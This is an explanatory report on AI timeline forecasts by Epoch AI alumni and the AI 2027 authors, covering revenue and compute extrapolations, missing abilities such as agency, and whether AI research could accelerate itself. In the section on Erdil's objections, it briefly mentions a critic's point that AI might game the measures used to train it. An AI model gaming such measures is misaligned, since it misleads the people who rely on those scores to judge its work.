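# Longer AI timelines from Epoch AI researchers, and what they imply for AI safety priorities

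## Who made the forecasts and what they predicted

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, such as the ability to do any job a person could do from home on a computer. Well-informed people disagree about these dates by decades. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) described the range of views in April 2025. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought more than a century might remain. Ege Erdil himself expected the full automation of remote work to take about 20 years. He noted that most of the world would consider this estimate aggressive, while most people in AI expected full automation much sooner.

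Forecasters usually state a timeline as a median. A median of 20 years means they think the milestone is as likely to arrive within 20 years as it is to arrive later or never. Erdil put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at around 30%, so a "long" timeline in this debate still includes a considerable chance of early arrival.

### The forecasters and their employers

Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress, when he wrote the essay. Much of Epoch's work is about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, describes how forecasters use compute to predict when AI will have a given ability. They estimate how much compute an AI with that ability would need, and then when anyone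 will have that much. They account for better algorithms by lowering the amount needed.

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch, and Matthew Barnett was a staff researcher there, according to their profiles on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. They and Erdil have since left and founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces with email inboxes, chat and code editors, where AI agents attempt tasks and earn rewards for success. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025, as they were launching the company. Although their timelines were long, the founders expected AI to do all work eventually and meant to help bring that about. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

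Google was negotiating for Mechanize's technology and staff by August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind that month, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers also moved, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays Business Insider and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize. Sina described the company as having lost its founding team but did not mention Barnett, so his current position is unconfirmed. Erdil is also at Google DeepMind. Patel introduced him as a researcher there on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel, whose two interviews supply several of the figures below, disclosed in 2025 that he was an angel investor in Mechanize.

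AI 2027 is the best-known statement of the short-timeline view that Erdil was arguing against. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others released the scenario in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research in 2027 and soon afterwards builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario and has since revised its dates.

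### The 2023 dialogue

Kokotajlo and Erdil had already set out their disagreement in November 2023, in a three-hour written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Habryka, who organized it, asked each of them when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

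Cotra and Kokotajlo both reasoned from a compute-centred model and differed mainly over how much compute and tinkering it would take to build the AI. Erdil's forecast instead combined two possibilities. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would judge such a model to have captured all or most of what mattered, and said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of that. If the model was importantly wrong, he saw no other clear path to AI of that kind, so he defaulted to the long timescales that suit a technology nobody has a concrete plan for building.

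His 40-year median therefore combined forecasts for two quite different worlds. With equal weight on each, the median is the date by which the chances of arrival in the two worlds add up to 100%. As an invented example, the median would be 40 years if arrival by then were 85% likely in the first world and 15% likely in the second. Evidence about which world is real can move this median a long way, even if the forecast for each world stays the same.

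Erdil also thought that Kokotajlo had left too little room for unexpected problems. Kokotajlo replied that such an allowance makes no sense for an established trend. He pointed out that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, because people plan badly. He conceded that he had overestimated how single-mindedly AI companies would take the fastest route, and thought this error had shifted his forecast by a few years. All three agreed that they would shorten their timelines substantially if AI became much better at transfer learning, for example by training on one genre of video game and then quickly picking up another.

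### Two poles inside Epoch

Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, published a similar exchange between Erdil and Barnett on 28 March 2025, titled "Is it 3 years, or 3 decades away?" They presented themselves as the two extremes of opinion within the institute. Barnett said that in internal forecasting exercises he tended to be at or near the aggressive end, with a couple of colleagues close to him. Erdil's median forecast was about 35 years until economic growth stays above 5% a year for a couple of years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. They thought Barnett's timeline was longer than Amodei's by about the same ratio.

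Barnett expected most of AI's effect to come from ordinary work across the whole economy, and comparatively little from brilliant artificial scientists. He called this a standard view at Epoch, and it is compatible with either man's predicted dates. Erdil wrote a month later that many others at Epoch had much shorter timelines than his. Epoch returned to the subject in a September 2025 episode called "Forecasting AI progress until 2040". The median forecasts of three people who have left are a poor guide to what its present staff believe.

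The table gives each forecast with its date and milestone. Where a forecaster gave only a number of years, the calendar year shown is that number added to the forecast's date.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Calendar year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI able to replace 99% of jobs then fully remote | 4 years | 2027 | Habryka and colleagues |
| Nov 2023 | Cotra | Same | 13 years | 2036 | Habryka and colleagues |
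| Nov 2023 | Erdil | Same | 40 years | 2063 | Habryka and colleagues |
| Mar 2025 | Erdil | AI able to do any job that people could in principle do remotely | About 30 years | 2055 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Mar 2025 | Erdil | US or world growth above 5% a year, for a couple of years running | About 35 years | 2060 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Mar 2025 | Barnett | Same | 10 to 15 years | 2035–2040 | Erdil and Barnett |
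| Mar 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 30% a year | About 20 years, perhaps slightly more | 2045 or later | Erdil and Barnett |
| Apr 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years; 30% chance within ten | 2045 | Erdil |
| Apr 2025 | Besiroglu | AI able to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely | Five years, or 20%, sooner than Erdil | About 2040 | Patel |
| Apr 2025 | Erdil | Tenfold faster progress in AI algorithms for at least a few months, while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles | About 10% chance within a decade | By 2035 | Erdil |
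| Nov 2026 | Erdil | "Full automation" | Median | 2040 | Patel |
| Nov 2026 | Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Around 20% chance | Before 2029 | Patel |
| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | Same | Above 50% chance | Before 2029 | Patel |

### Why the dates do not line up

The milestone changes at almost every step in Erdil's rows (2063, 2055, 2045, 2040), so the dates don't form a single series. In 2023 the question covered 99% of jobs that were already fully remote. When Erdil recalled that question in March 2025, he described it as covering any job that could in principle be done remotely, which is a broader and presumably harder target. The fall from 40 years to 30 may therefore understate how far he had moved. Both of those milestones concern what AI is able to do. The April 2025 essay is about remote work that AI has actually taken over, which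 Erdil dates partly by the revenue AI would then earn. This milestone could come later than the others because companies can take years to adopt a system that already works.

Forecasting a milestone in economic growth requires estimating both when AI will be capable enough and whether it will then raise growth that much. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that an AI as good as people at everything, and needing little enough compute to run widely, would push growth above 30% a year. At 75%, the growth milestone reaches even odds only once the capability is about 67% likely to have arrived, since 0.67 × 0.75 is roughly 0.5. This is why his median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, while his median for AI capable of producing it was 10 to 15 years or even less. Comparing his growth median with Erdil's date for remote work would understate their disagreement.

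The April 2025 interview has caused confusion over whether Erdil's forecast was 20 years or 30. Patel presented it as a conversation about AI being 30 years away, and its opening chapter is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas). But when he asked for a date for an AI that could simply replace a remote worker, Erdil answered "around 2045", which was 20 years away. Less than a minute later Patel asked why it would take "another 30", a number neither guest had given. Thirty years matches what Erdil had told Barnett in the March podcast, so the number may come from that earlier estimate, or it may just be loose rounding. The 2045 date is safer to quote because Erdil stated it himself and it matches his essay of the same month. He didn't explain in the essay why his estimate had fallen from 30 years to 20.

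The latest figure is the hardest to interpret. In his notes to the November 2026 episode, Patel gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040 but doesn't define the phrase. If it means remote work, Erdil's date is five years earlier than the 2045 he gave in April 2025. If it also includes physical work, his view has shifted further, because the 2045 date covered only remote work. Erdil now also thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely. Patel's notes put the odds at around 20% before 2029, while Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years. He meant a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software while compute stays roughly fixed, which might produce about ten years of progress in six months. In 2025 he had given a milder version of this event about a 10% chance over a whole decade.

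Erdil also made a smaller prediction that is easier to check. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In April 2025 he had said AI was still very far from being able to pick up a generic Steam game. In the same conversation, Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model finished one that was released too late to be in its training data.

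### "Update all the way"

In the March 2025 podcast, Erdil said he had made two mistakes in the 2023 dialogue. He had been too pessimistic about mathematics, guessing that models might take about twice as long as they did to reach the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also underestimated how fast revenue would grow at the leading AI laboratories. He had thought it might reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year after a decade, but by 2025 that looked likely to happen in 2028 or 2029. He considered the second mistake much more important because revenue measures economic usefulness more objectively than feats of reasoning do. OpenAI's sales were roughly tripling each year, and the company's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer seemed implausible to him.

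Barnett asked Erdil whether he had moved towards longer timelines at any time in the past three years. If every revision had shortened them, Barnett argued, the next one was predictable, and Erdil should "update all the way" now and adopt Barnett's view, or even Kokotajlo's. Erdil answered that he did not think Kokotajlo's timelines were right, and that he had not revised his own often enough to infer a bias. He added that before he knew much about AI, he might have put his median estimate for 30% growth about 200 years away. Barnett had started with an estimate of the late 21st century. He suggested that perhaps they had started from different places and were responding to the evidence in the same way, and Erdil thought that might be so.

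Barnett's challenge rests on a sound rule of probability. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after seeing the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Anyone who can predict the direction of their next revision, on average, should make it now. But the rule applies to expected revisions, so a forecaster can follow it and still revise in the same direction many times in a row. If AI is in fact going to arrive early, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who began with a late date will mostly revise towards earlier ones. Two or three revisions are too few to distinguish that forecaster from a stubborn one, so Erdil's reply was reasonable when he gave it.

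Erdil's stated date moved to 2045 within weeks of the podcast's release and was 2040 by November 2026. That is the late end of the 2035 to 2040 range Barnett gave in March 2025 for AI capable of transforming the economy, though the comparison is loose because the milestones have shifted.

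## Erdil's argument that automation will take decades

Erdil supported his 2045 date with two calculations. One extrapolates AI revenue until it matches what employers pay for remote work, and the other extrapolates the supply of computing power until it rivals that of human brains. Both depend on his view of which abilities AI still lacks, which he and Barnett had debated a month earlier.

### The revenue calculation

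Erdil objected to a common argument for automation within a few years, that AI has come a long way in five years and has little left to learn. He said it extrapolates a trend without specifying which one. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over, and labor's share of the US economy has changed so little that extrapolating it would put automation a century or more away. He preferred to extrapolate revenue, especially that of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, which publishes accounts every quarter and sells to both AI laboratories and large technology companies.

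Erdil's target is the amount the world pays for remote work. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of those wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the world total would be about $30 trillion. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. NVIDIA's revenue was then about $157 billion a year, so it would have to double about seven times to reach that target, which would take seven to eight years if growth continued at the same rate.

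Erdil expected the growth rate to fall. Since early 2023, NVIDIA had been adding a fairly steady $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic. Under steady additions, the growth rate halves every time revenue doubles. He assumed it would fall by about 30% instead, which is between steady additions and a constant growth rate. His precedent was the internet, where companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has since doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation.

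Suppose, for illustration, that revenue must double seven times and that the first doubling takes one year. If growth doesn't slow, all seven doublings take 7 years. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, the next six take 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, for a total of 26. If the growth rate halves each time, the total is 127 years.

Erdil wrote that the exact figure was not essential because any allowance for a slowdown would yield multi-decade timelines. But this is false under the same arithmetic, which gives about 10 years if growth falls 10% per doubling and about 15 if it falls 20%. The total reaches two decades only if growth falls by about a quarter per doubling, so his conclusion requires a substantial slowdown, for which he offers one industry as a precedent.

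The $20 trillion target is also only a rough marker of full automation. NVIDIA receives only part of what customers pay for AI, and an AI worker may cost less than the person it replaces. For either reason, automation could arrive before NVIDIA's revenue matches the wage bill. But companies buy chips in the hope of future earnings, so chip sales can run well ahead of the work AI is doing.

### Revenue since the essay

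NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about $463 billion. The slowest of the three curves, which adds $20 billion to the annual rate each quarter, would have reached about $300 billion, so it was already too low.

The other two are harder to tell apart. NVIDIA's revenue has doubled about 1.6 times since January 2025, while the illustration would give about 1.75 doublings by now with no slowdown and about 1.5 with a 30% slowdown. The change in the growth rate is more informative. Revenue grew at about 64% a year over the first nine months of that period and by 103% over the next twelve, so growth sped up when Erdil expected it to slow. Over those twelve months, revenue followed the curve with no slowdown.

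Nvidia does expect its growth to slow. It forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be 12% more than the previous quarter. For its next financial year it expects growth of about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Measured in doublings per year, a drop from 103% growth to 75% is a slowdown of about a fifth, which is milder than Erdil's 30%.

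NVIDIA's revenue would now have to double about 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion. The table repeats the illustration from this starting point, again assuming that the next doubling takes one year.

| Change in growth with each doubling | Starting in January 2025 | Starting in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years (2032) | 5.4 years (2032) |
| Falls by 30% | 26 years (2051) | 14 years (about 2040) |
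| Halves | 127 years (2152) | 45 years (about 2071) |

The middle row moves from 2051 to about 2040 because the slowdown did not start on schedule. Patel's notes from November 2026 also give 2040 as Erdil's median for full automation, though the match may be a coincidence. Anyone who always expects the slowdown to begin immediately will keep moving the date earlier until growth slows.

Anthropic has grown much faster than NVIDIA. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Its annualized revenue run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding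 a year's worth of monthly subscriptions, so one strong month inflates the figure. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its run rate then stalled at about $50 billion, roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes these figures to the Wall Street Journal and describes strong competition for business customers, especially from Anthropic. The stall is therefore weak evidence about total demand for AI.

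Neither company's growth matches any one of Erdil's curves. Anthropic's twelvefold rise in a year is far above even the path with no slowdown, but its growth then fell by much more than 30% in less than one doubling. Together the two companies earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, while NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in its most recent quarter. The two sums need not match, because many other companies buy those chips and the chips last for years, but the gap shows how heavily chip sales depend on expected earnings. Ehsan adds that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back to them as cloud spending. If investors lost confidence, Erdil's comparison with the dotcom boom would look much stronger.

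The AI Futures Project uses revenue growth to reach a very different forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive: an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. They estimate how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) such an AI requires in three ways: from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, from how much it speeds up programmers, and from revenue. All three methods give similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because each method sets the same quantity inside the same model. In August 2026, the overall medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

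These forecasts do not directly contradict Erdil's reading of revenue, because an Automated Coder could arrive while people still do most remote work and AI revenue is far below $20 trillion. The disagreement is over whether automated coding would then speed up everything else. Erdil doubted that it would.

### Comparing chips with brains

The 20-year figure comes from Erdil's compute calculation. If chips keep improving at their current rate, a dollar will buy about 3e20 FLOP (a 3 followed by 20 zeros) in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3e33 FLOP a year, or about 1e26 FLOP per second. Erdil puts one human brain at 1e15 FLOP per second, so eight billion brains come to 8e24, about a tenth of what that spending would buy. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-center chips supplied around 4e21 FLOP per second, the equivalent of four million brains.

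Erdil made this comparison because he expected AI to need at least as much compute, at first, as the people whose remote work it takes over. But his calculation counts every brain on Earth and multiplies the total by ten. If compute grew at a steady rate from 4e21 in 2024 to 1e26 in 2045, it would match all human brains by about 2040. By about 2035, it would match a tenth of them, which is a rough guess at the share of people whose work can be done remotely. Erdil chose the later point partly because $10 trillion a year is an enormous sum and AI might use compute less efficiently than brains do. He also described it as the point where AI work overtakes all human work in economic importance, not just remote work.

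The brain estimate is very uncertain, and making it a hundred times larger or smaller moves the date by about nine years on the same growth path. Equal compute also doesn't guarantee equal ability. In the March 2025 podcast with Barnett, Erdil estimated that a human brain uses about 1e24 FLOP over its training, and noted that AI developers had recently reached that scale without matching human competence. He concluded that AI software was much less efficient than the brain.

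On some tasks, though, AI needs far less compute than a person. Erdil replied that this advantage shrinks as AI takes on harder work. He estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent.

He also pointed to the AI industry's revenue per chip, which in 2025 was about $10,000 a year for each H100 (then a standard AI chip) or its equivalent. This was close to world output per person and had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, even though models had become much more capable. Erdil would not have been surprised if it fell by 2030. Anthropic's revenue has since grown twelvefold in a year, while NVIDIA's sales doubled. Unless Anthropic's share of the world's chips rose just as sharply, it now earns more per chip than it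 did.

### Moravec's paradox and the missing abilities

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had almost no time to refine abilities such as algebra. In their podcast, Erdil and Barnett derived a rule of thumb from this: if nearly everyone performs a task about equally well, evolution has probably optimized it, and it will be hard for machines to match human performance. Barnett's example was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can manage. Human ability at chess, by contrast, varies enormously, since computers needed about a 100,000-fold gain in computing power and software to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion.

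Erdil thought the most important missing ability was agency, by which he meant making a plan, carrying it out and adapting it when circumstances change. He gave the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a human player what to do. He also described a puzzle in which one of 16 numbered files contains a password, opening a file costs a dollar, and an empty file means that all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random.

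Barnett had seen similar failures. When he gave OpenAI's agent Operator routine computer tasks, it kept returning to the same page or could not work out which button to press. But he was more impressed by how quickly models overcame such weaknesses. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they had gone from little better than guessing to expert level within about a year. Erdil answered that models kept failing at new puzzles that a person would find no harder than the old ones, so he could not tell how many weaknesses remained.

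They also disagreed over what would come next. Barnett thought the main obstacle was that models lost track of long conversations and projects, and that fixing this alone could be worth a great deal. Erdil agreed that such a fix could bring in trillions of dollars a year, but considered agency a separate problem, since models also failed at short tasks. He expected another advance as large as the one in mathematics before 2030, but probably not in agency. Barnett suggested that several abilities might be worth much more together than separately, in which case past economic effects would be a poor guide to future ones. Erdil agreed, which is in tension with the revenue extrapolation he published a month later.

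Barnett argued for 10 to 15 years partly because AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If three or four such areas remained, he reasoned, another decade or so might be enough. Erdil replied that those three advances had required compute to grow by about nine orders of magnitude, or a billionfold, and that the world could not repeat this growth at the same speed. Barnett called this a very good point. Besiroglu used the same rate, one major ability per three orders of magnitude, in his April 2025 interview with Patel. At that rate, three or four more abilities would require nine to twelve more orders of magnitude.

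The count is a weak basis for predicting a date, because it has only three data points and grouping abilities differently would change the answer. Erdil suspected that more abilities were missing than people realized. He also expected progress on agency to come from a new method, as it had with reasoning models, so the compute needed for past advances may not predict how much the next one will need. With no clear trend to extend, he gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by 2030.

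### Automation and reinvestment in GATE

*GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation*, released in March 2025 by Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch, describes more formally how compute leads to automation. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. Training compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can perform, and the compute used to run AI determines how much of that work it does. People move to the remaining tasks, which limit how much total output can rise because tasks depend on one another. Some of the extra output then goes into more chips, equipment and research, and the cycle repeats.

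This is the feedback loop Erdil considered most plausible, in which broad automation makes the economy richer and the added wealth funds more AI. GATE cannot determine when that will happen, because its users choose how much training compute full automation requires. It also assumes that investors foresee the returns and spend accordingly, which brings automation earlier than if they hesitated. A date from the model's default settings therefore depends on those assumptions, whereas Erdil's median is a personal forecast.

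### Abilities and economic effects in 2026

Models have produced interesting mathematical ideas since April 2025, when Patel's guests could still say that none had. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

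Erdil's timeline depended little on progress in mathematics. He and Barnett saw mathematics as a small part of the economy, and Moravec's paradox implies that machines would excel at it. The proofs are therefore weaker evidence against his timeline than they first appear. Progress in agency would be stronger evidence. Erdil said that if models became competent at Pokémon games for which they had learned no walkthrough, he would revise his view more than he had in response to revenue growth.

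Besiroglu's similar test was to finish an unfamiliar video game. Erdil's latest prediction is that AI will soon beat any game on Steam, which suggests he expects AI to overcome this obstacle quickly. This is still a forecast, and beating any game is much harder than finishing one. There are also signs of progress on the computer tasks that Barnett's agent had failed. Forlini reported that one early tester who disliked much about GPT-6.2 still praised its ability to use a computer.

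Vision remains a weak point for AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Moravec's paradox predicts this pattern, though the gap between models and people on simple questions has become small. Occasional errors of this kind would still be a problem for an agent that works through hundreds of steps on a screen.

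AI's measured economic effects are modest so far. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. These figures are hard to reconcile with AI already replacing remote workers on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about what AI could do, since adoption can lag behind ability.

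## Whether AI can rapidly speed up its own development

AI could transform AI research long before it shows up in productivity statistics. In AI 2027, a company reaches superintelligence by first automating its own research. Erdil disagreed with this scenario mainly because he expected progress to speed up only once AI had taken over much of the economy.

### The case in AI 2027

Lifland explained the mechanism in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI becomes especially good at coding, and by early 2026 it helps people improve AI software 1.5 times as fast as they could alone. In early 2027 it comes close to automating coding completely. The automated programmers speed up the rest of AI research, which produces better AI researchers. Superintelligence follows about a year later, without AI having to take over any other profession first.

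AI research may be easier to automate than most office work because success is easier to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives the example that a computer can automatically score how well a model predicts text it has never seen. AI can practice against this score, so it might become superb at improving AI while remaining a poor video editor. The improvements would then spread to other work, since good methods tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works well for generating images. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

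Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### When the loop accelerates

AI that can do research can lead to a software-only singularity only if it improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

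Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This feedback loop accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency, because the AI workforce then grows faster than the work required for the next doubling.

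Suppose the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months. If each doubling makes software 2.8 times as efficient, the next three take about 9, 6 and 4 months. If each makes it only 1.6 times as efficient, they take about 15, 19 and 23 months, so progress slows.

A shortage of experimental compute makes the condition harder to meet, because researchers have to test their ideas and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. Suppose labor and experimental compute matter equally, so that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. Quadrupling the number of researchers then only doubles the speed of research, and to meet the condition, each doubling of research must more than quadruple software efficiency. In the 2.8-fold example, the next three doublings now take 14, 17 and 20 months, so the loop slows down instead of accelerating. If labor cannot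 replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers would have to wait for experimental results.

Better software could ease this shortage by reducing the compute that experiments need. If the compute needed fell at the same rate for every experiment, the original, easier condition would apply again. But researchers would gain little from running small experiments with less compute if they could only test the important ideas at the largest scale.

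### Erdil's objections

Erdil doubted that AI would automate research much before other remote work. He argued that research takes place in messy workplaces and involves far more than writing code and reasoning about results. One critic told Patel that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure that AI cannot game. Patel suggested measures that would be hard to game, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game.

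Faster coding is weak evidence that AI can rapidly speed up its own development, because coding is only part of research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Thomas Kwa works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

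Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a METR study that found AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for all AI research labor.

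Erdil also argued that progress needs experiments and data, so even an enormous increase in thinking would stall if these did not keep up. Patel described a study he ran with a Princeton student that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI could learn to do inside a laboratory. The study is less informative about agency, the ability Erdil thought most important, because learning to carry out a plan at work may require data from real workplaces.

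Erdil also objected that many important software advances work only at large scale, so software progress could slow if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that support this objection. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer cut the compute needed about sixfold in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. At the scale of the original 2017 transformer, the extrapolated reduction is 91-fold.

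In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. The problem is largest when someone compares today's methods with much older ones at today's scale, because part of the measured gain comes from growth in compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would leave little time for compute to grow between measurements, and he asks them to publish data that would test this. Even if he is right, finding the next advance may take large experiments.

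Erdil called his arguments "not very strong" and thought that if they failed, a software-only singularity was about as likely as not. He also gave a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration within a decade. Together, these estimates imply about a 20% chance that his arguments fail, which is low for arguments he considered weak.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, then revised it to 70–90% in August.

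The scenario's accuracy varied by subject. In the scenario, AI solved 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best actual model managed 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for the loop, was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

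At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this shifted the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo could move his own median for automated coding earlier, even though events were running behind the scenario, because his median was already later than the scenario's date.

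| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April revision. METR measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo had assumed that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and he changed that to every four. He also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder must manage with 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. New measurements supported the faster doubling, but the lower requirement was mostly a judgment.

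A larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather depend on entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

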